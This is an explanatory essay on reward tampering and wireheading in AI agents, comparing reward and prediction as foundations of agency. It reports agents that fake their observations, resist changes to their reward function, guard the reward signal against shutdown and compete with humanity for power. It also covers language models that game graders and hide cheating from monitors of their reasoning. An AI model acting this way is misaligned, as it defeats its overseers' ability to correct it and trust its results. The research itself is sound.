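Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study a general device of this kind called the delusion box. The agent's action consists of an ordinary action and a small program d. The environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the box applies d to it, so the agent observes o = d(oᵉ). At first, d leaves oᵉ unchanged.

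A reinforcement-learning agent will set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it could earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), because the agent could earn no more than 1 per step even if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

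p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.9 per step without the delusion box will use it by the time the agent is 91% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

They also consider a goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by its observations and halves in value with each step taken to reach it. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal without the box and three to fake the observations with it. Reaching the goal is then worth 2⁻¹⁰, and faking it is worth at least p × 2⁻³, where p is the agent's probability that the fake will work. The agent will choose the box if p is above 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility from each correct prediction, will set the box to output something easy to predict.

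Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the environment outside the box from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as arguments, not full proofs.

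The reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves. This matters if the environment can change the agent's program. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent with a box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because only a change to its program can lower its reward.

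### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a remedy in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. If the utility depends on a single fact, such as whether the parcel is at the depot, it is

u(h) = P(true|h,q) × u(true) + P(false|h,q) × u(false)

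Suppose the courier's phone is right 95% of the time. After a road trip and the message "delivered", the probability that the parcel arrived rises from 0.9 to 0.994, and the utility of the history is 5.97. If the courier has altered the phone, the message is no longer evidence, so the probability stays at 0.9 if the courier made the trip and at 0 if it stayed at home. The courier gains nothing by altering the phone and loses a way to find out when a parcel needs replacing. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes his beliefs about a make-believe world but not about the real one.

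The designer has to define the utility before the agent has learned the model, which makes the definition difficult. Hibbard suggests writing specifications, such as descriptions, images or sounds, that the agent later matches to structures in its model. Until the model is good enough, the agent follows a separate training utility that rewards learning. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps searching. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a specification. Hibbard demonstrates the method with two simple examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

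On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that the method needs an accurate model but argues that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their utility function.

Even when the model is accurate, the match can be wrong. Pictures of parcels at a depot might match the part of the model that represents the depot, or the part that represents images from the depot's camera. In the second case, the agent would again be maximising a signal. Models trained like MuZero's pose a further problem, because their hidden states need not correspond to anything a designer could describe.

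### When a better model replaces the old one

Even a correct match between an agent's utility function and its world model may not last. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an ontological crisis as what an agent faces when it adopts a new model in which its old utility function may have no clear meaning. Suppose a designer tells an agent to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

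AIXI avoids such crises because its utility depends only on its percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those. A utility defined over percepts still applies after any change of model, but it gives the agent a reason to tamper with its percepts. Defining utility over the model's states removes that reason, but the utility may no longer apply once the agent adopts a better model.

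De Blanc's solution is to translate the utility function. A map φ assigns to each state s of the new model a probability for each state s₀ of the old one, and the new utility is an average of the old values:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s₀|s) × U_old(s₀), summed over all old states s₀

A second map translates in the other direction. To check the two maps, one can translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The translated prediction should be close to the new model's own. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and the two models should also predict similar observations. A search program adjusts both maps to minimise the total mismatch.

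De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to its counterpart and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. As desired, the right end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0.

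Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new middle position a utility of about 0.5. The old goal doesn't determine whether this value is right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

### When predictions run out

A model can also stop making predictions. AIXI's mixture includes programs that at some point produce no further percepts, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of all the ways a history x could continue may add up to less than the probability of x itself. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

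L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xy), summed over every possible next symbol y

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from reward to a broad class of utility functions over histories, so they must assign a value to histories with no predicted continuation. One interpretation treats L(x), the probability not assigned to any continuation of history x, as the probability that the agent dies after x, and gives the finished history its own utility. Another treats L(x) as ignorance, meaning that the missing probability could belong to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate this ignorance with a Choquet integral, which in effect assumes the worst continuation.

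The choice can change what the agent does. In their example, action 1 always pays 1, and action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before it pays. Rewards at successive steps have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the loss means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = ⅔

and the agent prefers action 1. If the loss means ignorance, even the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, because the environment has no smaller reward. This adds another ⅔, so action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

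Subtracting 2 from every reward would normally not change the agent's choice. But death is still worth 0, so under the death interpretation the values become −1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the agent switches to action 2. Under the ignorance interpretation, both values fall by 2 and their order stays the same. The two interpretations agree when 0 is the smallest possible reward, because the worst continuation is then worth 0, the same as death.

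Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Their agent also needs a continuous utility function, meaning that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if the first press of a button gives a reward of 1 − 1/t at step t and there is no discounting, waiting one more step is always better.

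Their framework lets a designer replace the reward with almost any continuous utility function, but it provides no method for writing one that refers to parcels rather than messages about parcels.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

In many artificial agents, the reward comes from a program that the agent might be able to change. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with this reward function from tampering with the information it receives. Rewriting the rule that gives a reward of 6 for a delivery is an example of the first kind, and altering the phone is an example of the second.

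Their remedy for the second problem is current-reward-function optimisation. Let Rₖ be the reward function in place at step k. An ordinary agent choosing at step t predicts the rewards it will receive, which depend on any later changes to the function:

Rₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) + Rₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂) + …

The modified agent predicts the same states but evaluates them all with today's function:

Rₜ(sₜ₊₁) + Rₜ(sₜ₊₂) + …

Suppose the courier could rewrite its reward function to give 100 a day for staying at home. An ordinary agent predicts that it would receive 100 a day and makes the change. The modified agent predicts the same reward but judges the plan by today's function, which gives 0 for a day at home, so it delivers the parcel. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own program.

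The modified agent may also resist changes its designers want. Suppose a dispatcher plans to start paying for medicine instead of letters tomorrow. If the courier takes into account that its later choices will follow the new reward function, it predicts that it will stop delivering letters. That is a loss under today's reward function, so the courier has a reason to avoid the dispatcher. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, such an agent avoids its user and the settings of its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks.

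A second version ignores this effect. It plans as if it will keep using its current function, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause a change. It delivers letters until the dispatcher changes the function, then delivers medicine. The drawback is that its plan relies on a false prediction about its own behaviour.

Both versions need to keep predictions and values separate, and an explicit world model makes that possible. A simple Q-learner updates its values from the rewards it receives, so if it accidentally rewrote its reward function, it would learn that staying at home is worth 100.

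Neither version protects the function's input. If today's function takes the phone's display as its input, it will give a full score to a future in which the phone falsely displays "delivered". Ring and Orseau likewise note that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box. A designer who wants to prevent both kinds of tampering could follow Hibbard and apply today's function to the inferred state of the world, but would then face the matching problem and ontological crises.

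### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Nobody knows how to write a utility function for a goal such as "make the world better", so designers may use a reward signal instead. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent trained this way would probably seize control of the signal, with catastrophic results for people.

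Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an essay for The Decoder, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. In all the agent's past data, the number on the box and the number the camera read were the same. The data therefore fit two models equally well, one in which the reward equals the number on the box and one in which it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test which model is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

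| | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Test with paper | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The test rules out the model in which reward depends on the box. The agent then maximises the number the camera records. It can always make a high number slightly more secure, for example by guarding the camera against asteroids or against people who want to switch the agent off. Its objective has no stopping point, so it would compete with humanity for all available energy.

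The argument has six premises:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the model in which reward follows the box.
- Testing the two models is cheap.
- An agent can gain enough power to secure the signal.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for that power.

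The first four give the agent a reason to run the test. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step, could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera, and has 100 steps left. If the agent forgoes one step's reward to run the test, it loses 0.6 for a possible gain of 0.4 × 99 = 39.6. The test is worthwhile if the agent assigns the camera model a probability above about 1.5%. An agent that maximised only its next reward would gain nothing from the test.

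### Which premises are in dispute?

Cohen himself gives exceptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. For a chess program, "reward follows winning" is a far simpler model than one of a planet containing a computer that runs the chess game and could be tampered with. The program would give the second model little weight and could hardly test it through chess moves. The premise about bias is more plausible for an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers to do its work, since the camera model then adds little complexity.

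Designers might try to create a bias on purpose by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt the model "reward follows the camera unless someone presses the button", which also fits the data. But he thinks enough such complications might make the camera model too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to study the idea. He has also designed an agent that violates the premise about rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

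The interviewer questions whether an agent would need to take over the world, since changing a number in its own memory seems much easier. Cohen answers that people would soon shut down an agent that did only this, so an agent planning for long-term reward would also secure its position. That answer depends on the premises about power, which are claims about the physical and political world that no theorem about agents can establish.

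The most contested premise of the argument concerns the agent's hypotheses about reward. Cohen supports it with the example of an agent that plays many new video games, 50 times each. To score well, the agent has to work out early in each game what earns reward and then pursue that. Critics can accept this and still deny that the agent would tamper. An agent that wants to win each game fairly would investigate and score in the same way, but would not want a score it got by cheating. Past success is consistent with wanting to win fairly and with wanting a high score by any means, just as past rewards are consistent with both the box and the camera hypotheses.

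### Does training with reward make reward the goal?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed this objection in 2022, mainly for policy-gradient methods. In REINFORCE, the rule that updates the policy uses reward, but the policy, like the courier's θ, doesn't need to represent reward. Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but that this doesn't make reward the trained agent's goal.

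Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the computations that the robot uses to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no reason to press it, since training has never strengthened a desire to press it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and the robot would then collect less rubbish.

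Turner argues that training selects equally for collecting reward and for everything that goes along with it, such as clean floors. Turner is responding to the common argument that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things.

The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which Turner accepts is a reward maximiser by construction. It is also weaker for agents that use a learned reward predictor to choose or train their actions. The robot doesn't try to press its button partly because it has never pressed it, so training has never reinforced pressing. An agent like Dreamer also trains on imagined experience generated by its world model. If the model correctly predicts that pressing the button brings reward, imagined presses can reinforce pressing before the agent has ever done it. Whether the model makes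 that prediction depends on how it generalises from data that fit several explanations of reward.

Model-free training doesn't rule this out either, because the network may learn to plan, as the Sokoban agent did. But that agent's plans are about boxes and routes, so an agent can plan without having reward as its goal.

Turner had assumed that an agent would acquire its main goals before it learned what reward was. By 2025 he had dropped this argument, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

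### Language models that reason about their graders

Studies from 2025 show that language models can identify how a program will grade them and exploit the grading method. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. In some cases the reasoning contained explicit plans to get around the tests, for instance by making the code exit before the tests could run. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model learned to cheat without revealing its plans in its reasoning.

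The evaluation group METR found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 was asked for a faster program but instead searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. When METR asked o3 in ten trials whether the user wanted such cheating, it answered no every time, so it could tell the intended task from the score.

Turner separates this behaviour, which he calls specification gaming, from seeking reward for its own sake. A model that cheats on a test may want reward, or it may only have learned to pass tests. Its written reasoning doesn't establish which, because "to get a higher reward" can be a loose way to say "to do well" or a phrase the model picked up from texts about AI. Tampering with the reward function itself is stronger evidence that a model wants reward. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models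 on a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models changed that code in well under 1% of trials.

These results support the part of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about knowledge, since models do form accurate hypotheses about what determines their score. They give much less support to the claim that a model will then try to secure the reward signal. To test that claim, an experimenter would have to let a model choose between completing a task without reward and receiving reward without completing the task, across many kinds of task.

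## Can reward be reduced to prediction, or prediction to reward?

An agent that plans has both predictions and preferences, and several theories try to derive one from the other. Some researchers hold that an agent learns to predict because prediction helps it earn reward. Others treat action as a form of prediction, in which the agent predicts what a successful agent would do, or what it would itself like to observe, and then acts to make the prediction true.

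### Is reward enough to produce prediction?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They claim that pursuing almost any single goal in a rich enough environment will produce a wide range of abilities. This differs from the reward hypothesis, the claim that rewards can express any goal.

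A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, plan where to store them and remember the places. Even maximising a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could eventually require an agent to understand tides and invent machines for shaping stones. Silver and colleagues also explain knowledge as a means to reward. A newborn gazelle may have to flee from a lion before it has learned anything, so it needs some innate knowledge. But a human may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and no brain could store in advance what every possible life would require. The rest of the knowledge has to come from experience, and it can take forms such as predictions and models.

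Part of this thesis is true by definition, because if only agents with a certain ability can earn the most reward, then an agent that earns the most reward has that ability. The substantive claim is about which abilities are needed in real environments. *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a reply published by TechTalks, calls the thesis almost meaninglessly vague and criticises it for relying on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence.

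Silver and colleagues do have an example in AlphaZero, which learned openings, endgames and positional play from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But AlphaZero was given the rules of the game, so it didn't have to learn a world model. MuZero did have to learn one, but He and colleagues found it unreliable for actions MuZero seldom chose. AIQI needs even less of a model, since it predicts only its return. The thesis therefore supports the claim that reward produces whatever knowledge the agent needs to obtain it, which need not include a general ability to predict the environment.

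### One reward or several?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They object to the assumption that the reward is a single number, because people and animals have to balance several objectives.

Suppose a courier can choose among three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the third route earns 4 whatever the weights, and one of the other two earns at least 5. So no weights make the third route best, even though a customer who cares most about the worse of the two scores would want it. The designer could solve this by using the lower score as the reward, so the example shows a limit of weighted averages, not of all single-number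 rewards.

Strict priorities are harder to represent. If even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed, and both vary continuously, the ranking cannot be captured by assigning each outcome a single number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms exclude such preferences, so this disagreement is partly about whether a rational agent could have them.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with several reward signals can adapt faster when its goals change. If a courier's pay has depended only on speed, its past rewards contain no information about breakages. A courier that receives separate signals for speed and breakages can learn to predict both, then act on a new combination of them almost at once. Silver and colleagues allow agents to learn from observations as well as reward, so they could reply that the first courier also sees the broken parcels, but then reward is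 no longer the only source of the agent's knowledge.

### The cost of learning from reward

Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. An agent might need a million attempts to open a lock with a million combinations, for example.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in his October 2025 essay *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that a language model rewarded only for the outcome learns on the order of one bit per episode, though the episode may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

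A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and an agent that passes 1% of the time gets about 0.08 bits from each attempt. In Harwood and colleagues' analysis, the optimal policy for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions contains 46 bits of information about the environment. An agent that learned only from pass-or-fail results, and whose pass rate stayed at 1%, would need at least 570 attempts to acquire those 46 bits.

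An agent can learn much more from observations than from reward. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, said in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that an agent's transition model is "not learned from reward". The agent learns it by doing things and seeing what happens, and reward is a small but crucial part of what the model predicts. Reward can therefore explain why an agent needs predictions, even if the agent learns to make them from observations.

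### Sutton's case against language models

In the same interview, Sutton argues that large language models learn the wrong kind of prediction. They predict what a person would say, whereas a world model would predict what will happen. In conversation, a language model's next word is an action, but its training target doesn't include the world's response. Sutton also denies that predicting the next word is a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence the text. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. A deployed model also doesn't change its weights when something unexpected happens.

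Patel replies that imitating people gives a model a starting point for learning from results. Reinforcement learning has produced models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he argues that this was possible only because the models had first been trained on human text. He also objects to defining a world model by how a system acquired it instead of by what the system can do.

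The Qwen Team's benchmark supports Patel on this last point. Language models could partly predict how software would respond to an agent's actions, so their predictions are not limited to what people would say.

Patel also claims that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one word long. This claim is weaker, because during training on text the model's guess doesn't affect the next word it sees, so training never exposes it to the consequences of its own choices. Later reinforcement learning adds those consequences and a goal, which answers Sutton's objection about goals but not his objection that the model stops learning once it is in use. Patel accepts that the lack of continual learning is a real gap.

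In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models showed how much a system can gain from more computation, but that human text will eventually limit them because the world is far larger than the internet. Javed, his former student, adds that agents should practise in simulators they have learned themselves, since they can use experience to correct them.

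### Asking a predictor for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, try the opposite reduction and obtain actions from a predictor. They write recorded episodes as a repeating sequence of the return still to come, the state and the action, and train a transformer to predict each action from the items before it. To use the network, someone enters the return they want and the current state, and the agent takes the predicted action. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward it just received from the return it still has to earn.

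The network matched or outperformed the best model-free methods for learning from recordings, even though it doesn't estimate values or follow a policy gradient. The tests covered Atari games, simulated robots and a task that involves finding a key.

The method can fail when outcomes depend on chance. By Bayes' rule, the network learns

P(action | return) ∝ P(return | action) × P(action in the records)

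Suppose couriers chose the road and the ferry equally often, and the payments were the original 6 at the depot and 10 at the market. Only ferry trips earned 10, so a network given a target payment of 10 always chooses the ferry.

| Return requested | Predicted action | Average return earned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ferry | 5.0 |
| 6 | Road | 5.4 |
| 0 | Ferry five times in six | 5.07 |

Asking for 10 earns less on average than asking for 6. More data would not help, because the network's probabilities are already correct. The network predicts which route couriers took when they earned 10, but the courier needs to know which route earns more on average. Failed ferry trips do not affect that prediction, so even if each one cost the courier 1,000, a request for 10 would still lead to the ferry, with an average return of −495.

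*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes the same failure in a gambling task in which the best action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give random rewards. It shows that, even with unlimited data, such methods can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on chance in the environment. A designer could meet this condition by labelling each recorded trip with the average return for its route. A request for a return of 5.4 would then lead to the road. But that average is a Q-value, so this fix reintroduces the value estimate the method was meant to avoid.

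The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a different problem as the method's central limitation, its difficulty with combining good parts of separate episodes, known as trajectory stitching. Suppose some records show couriers earning 5 by sailing from home to an island and stopping there. Other couriers start elsewhere, pass through the island and earn 10 by going on to the market. A courier who started from home could earn 15, but no record from home shows a return above 5, so the network has no example of what to do when asked for 15. A Q-learner would value the island at 10 and find the combined route. QDT, a variant the book covers, relabels the recorded returns using values from Q-learning.

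### Treating one's own choices as evidence

Asking for a high return also distorts what the network infers about hidden facts. In the logbook example, the ferry rarely got through on rough days. If couriers had sailed at random, nine tenths of the trips that earned 10 would have been on calm days. Conditioning on a return of 10 therefore amounts to assuming that the sea is probably calm. *Shaking the foundations* classifies this as a delusion, because the agent chose the target return itself, so the target is not evidence about the weather.

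The same paper shows how such errors can build up over time. A model learns from an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. The model then has to play without knowing which machine is best. Let θ be the best machine, a the model's choice and o the result. The model can update its beliefs in two ways:

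- Own choice as evidence: P(θ|a,o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a|θ) × P(o|θ,a)
- Own choice as an intervention: P(θ|do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o|θ,a)

Suppose machine 1 is the best, but the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds in favour of machine 3 over machine 1 by three, since a loss has a probability of 0.25 on the best machine and 0.75 on any other. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds in favour of machine 3.

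In one run of 20 rounds, a model that made this mistake played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. It settled on the best machine in a second run and on a wrong one in a third. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs. These runs only illustrate the effect, which the calculation explains.

The corrected model still only imitates the expert. Once it has identified the best machine, it plays that machine 60% of the time and wins 55% of rounds, whereas a reward maximiser would win 75%. To do better, it would have to compare the predicted payouts and choose the largest, which the prediction task does not require.

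Correct training also requires an expert who is available to answer, because the model has to choose its own action and then learn what the expert would have done in the same situation. The paper describes learning this from recordings alone as an open problem. However, the error is negligible if the model's observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew. A language model can make the same error if it reads its own earlier answer as though an informed person had written it. Training a new model on such answers would reinforce the mistakes in them.

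### Active inference

Active inference, a framework developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, expresses preferences as probabilities. The agent has a model of its environment and a second distribution, C, which gives high probability to the states or observations it prefers. It acts to bring its forecast of these states or observations close to C.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the quantity that the agent minimises, called expected free energy, as the sum of risk and ambiguity:

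G(a) = Σₛ Q(s|a) log[Q(s|a)/C(s)] + Σₛ Q(s|a) H[P(o|s)]

Here Q(s|a) is the predicted probability of state s if the agent follows plan a. Risk, the sum that contains C, measures how far the forecast is from the preferred distribution, and is zero if they match. Ambiguity, the sum that contains the entropy H, measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state, so a courier who minimises ambiguity will tend to avoid foggy docks.

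Da Costa and colleagues translate a reward function into preferences with

C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

where β sets how strongly the agent prefers states with more reward. If the agent can see the state, ambiguity is zero and the formula becomes

−G(a) = β × expected reward + entropy of the predicted states + a constant

The courier's options then have the following scores, leaving out the constant and using natural logarithms:

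| Option | Expected reward | Entropy | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5.4 | 0.33 | 3.03 | 5.73 |
| Ferry | 5.0 | 0.69 | 3.19 | 5.69 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the courier takes the ferry because its outcome is less certain. Above about 0.92, the road's higher reward outweighs the ferry's uncertainty, and the courier takes the road. For any finite β, the agent gives some weight to variety, so it prefers a coin toss between two equally rewarded outcomes to either one for certain. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent. The translation therefore matches reward maximisation in general only as β grows without limit.

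### When does active inference maximise reward?

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited β, the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the best action only when the agent plans one step ahead. The scheme evaluates fixed sequences of actions, so it ignores the agent's ability to change its plan after seeing what happens.

Suppose a courier can take a guaranteed payment of 6 or walk to a fork, where a sign shows which of two bridges is open. Each bridge is equally likely to be open, and crossing the open one pays 10. A fixed plan such as "go to the fork, then turn left" earns 5 on average, so a courier using the standard scheme takes the 6. A courier who plans to read the sign and cross the open bridge can expect 10.

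Sophisticated inference, a recursive version from 2021, works backwards from the last step and assumes the agent will choose well after each observation. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward over any finite number of steps as β grows without limit. If several actions earn the same reward, it chooses the one that leaves the most varied future. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* argues for a similar equivalence between active inference and AIXI.

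These proofs assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the reward, and infers hidden states exactly. Practical versions use approximations, and Da Costa and colleagues regard it as an open question whether active inference can handle problems as large as those reinforcement learning now solves.

### The dark room

A well-known objection to active inference is that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, where nothing is hard to predict. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does something similar when it uses the delusion box to show itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

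Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the kind of creature the agent is. An animal's model includes the expectation that it will be fed and warm, so starving in a dark room would surprise it. The table gives a simple version of this reply. Staying at home is perfectly predictable, but it scores far below the other options because C assigns little probability to a day without pay.

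With this reply, the theory no longer implies absurd behaviour, but it uses "expect" in two senses. A courier whose ferry trips fail half the time should come to forecast failure half the time. If C were also a forecast, the courier would revise it in the same way and end up content with failing. To keep trying, the courier has to hold on to C even when events repeatedly go against it, which means treating C as a goal rather than a belief. An agent can learn C from rewards, just as it can learn a reward function, but not simply from how often things happen.

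Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise doesn't produce an intelligence that people can direct towards many different goals. This is true only of versions with fixed preferences, since the preferences C can encode any reward function on states. But the designer of a flexible version must still specify its goals through C, so it restates reward in a new mathematical form without deriving it from prediction.

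### When does a predictor become an agent?

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose building a predictor that has no goals. Their design, called Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent their uncertainty explicitly. In their account, agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they aim to build a highly intelligent system with no goals of its own and very limited means of acting. Sutton, by contrast, considers the lack of a goal a defect in language models.

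Silver and colleagues note that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions. AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor with a reward and a rule for selecting the best action. An agent also needs a way for its choices to affect the environment. A courier could build a simple agent from Scientist AI by asking it how likely each route is to succeed, multiplying each probability by the route's payment, and following the route with the highest result. A short program could automate these steps without changing the predictor. Keeping such a system from becoming an agent therefore depends on how people build it and on controlling how they use it.

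Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability were too high. This adds a small amount of agency, because its estimates determine which actions go ahead. But people define harm and set the threshold, and the guardrail can only accept or reject another system's plans. A predictor that chose its own experiments would be closer to an agent, since it would need some way to rank them. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has such a ranking, although it receives no external reward.

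The way designers score a predictor can also give it an incentive to act. Suppose a forecaster publishes a daily forecast of whether the next day's ferry will run. If it predicts a cancellation, passengers stay away and the owner cancels the trip, so a forecaster that predicts a cancellation every day will always be right. If its designers reward accuracy, training can favour self-fulfilling forecasts, and the forecaster becomes a reward maximiser whose actions are the forecasts it publishes.

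The designers can remove this incentive by scoring the forecaster only on events that its forecasts could not have influenced. They can also ask it what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The forecaster can't work this out from records of days when everyone read it alone, so it would again need to know what causes what.

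## Must an account of general intelligence put prediction at its centre?

Even if neither prediction nor reward reduces to the other, prediction could still be what matters most in intelligence. People who think so may be making any of three claims:

- Prediction defines intelligence, so being intelligent means predicting well.
- Intelligence needs a predictive mechanism, so nothing can behave intelligently without making predictions, however we define intelligence.
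- Learning to predict is the most practical route to intelligence, although other routes may exist.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a definition of flight need not refer to wings, even if wings are the most practical way to fly. The claims also require different evidence. A definition has to fit the cases that people already call intelligent. A single capable agent that predicted nothing would refute the claim about mechanism, but not the claim about practicality if it had needed a million times as much practice as an agent that did predict.

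### Intelligence as performance

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence by what an agent achieves. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π,μ), summed over all environments μ

Here V(π,μ) is the expected total reward of π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum covers every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so it needs no discount rate.

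Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in a single 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about a millionth, while an agent that earned 0.5 in a single 3-bit environment would score 0.0625. Legg and Hutter therefore rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that has no model of its environment. The program records how much reward has followed each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the best record. AIXI has the highest possible score.

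The formula contains only rewards and the complexity of environments, and Legg and Hutter say explicitly that it places no limits on an agent's internal workings. Prediction does play a part in their reasons for choosing the weights, because they appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight favours agents that generalise in the usual way.

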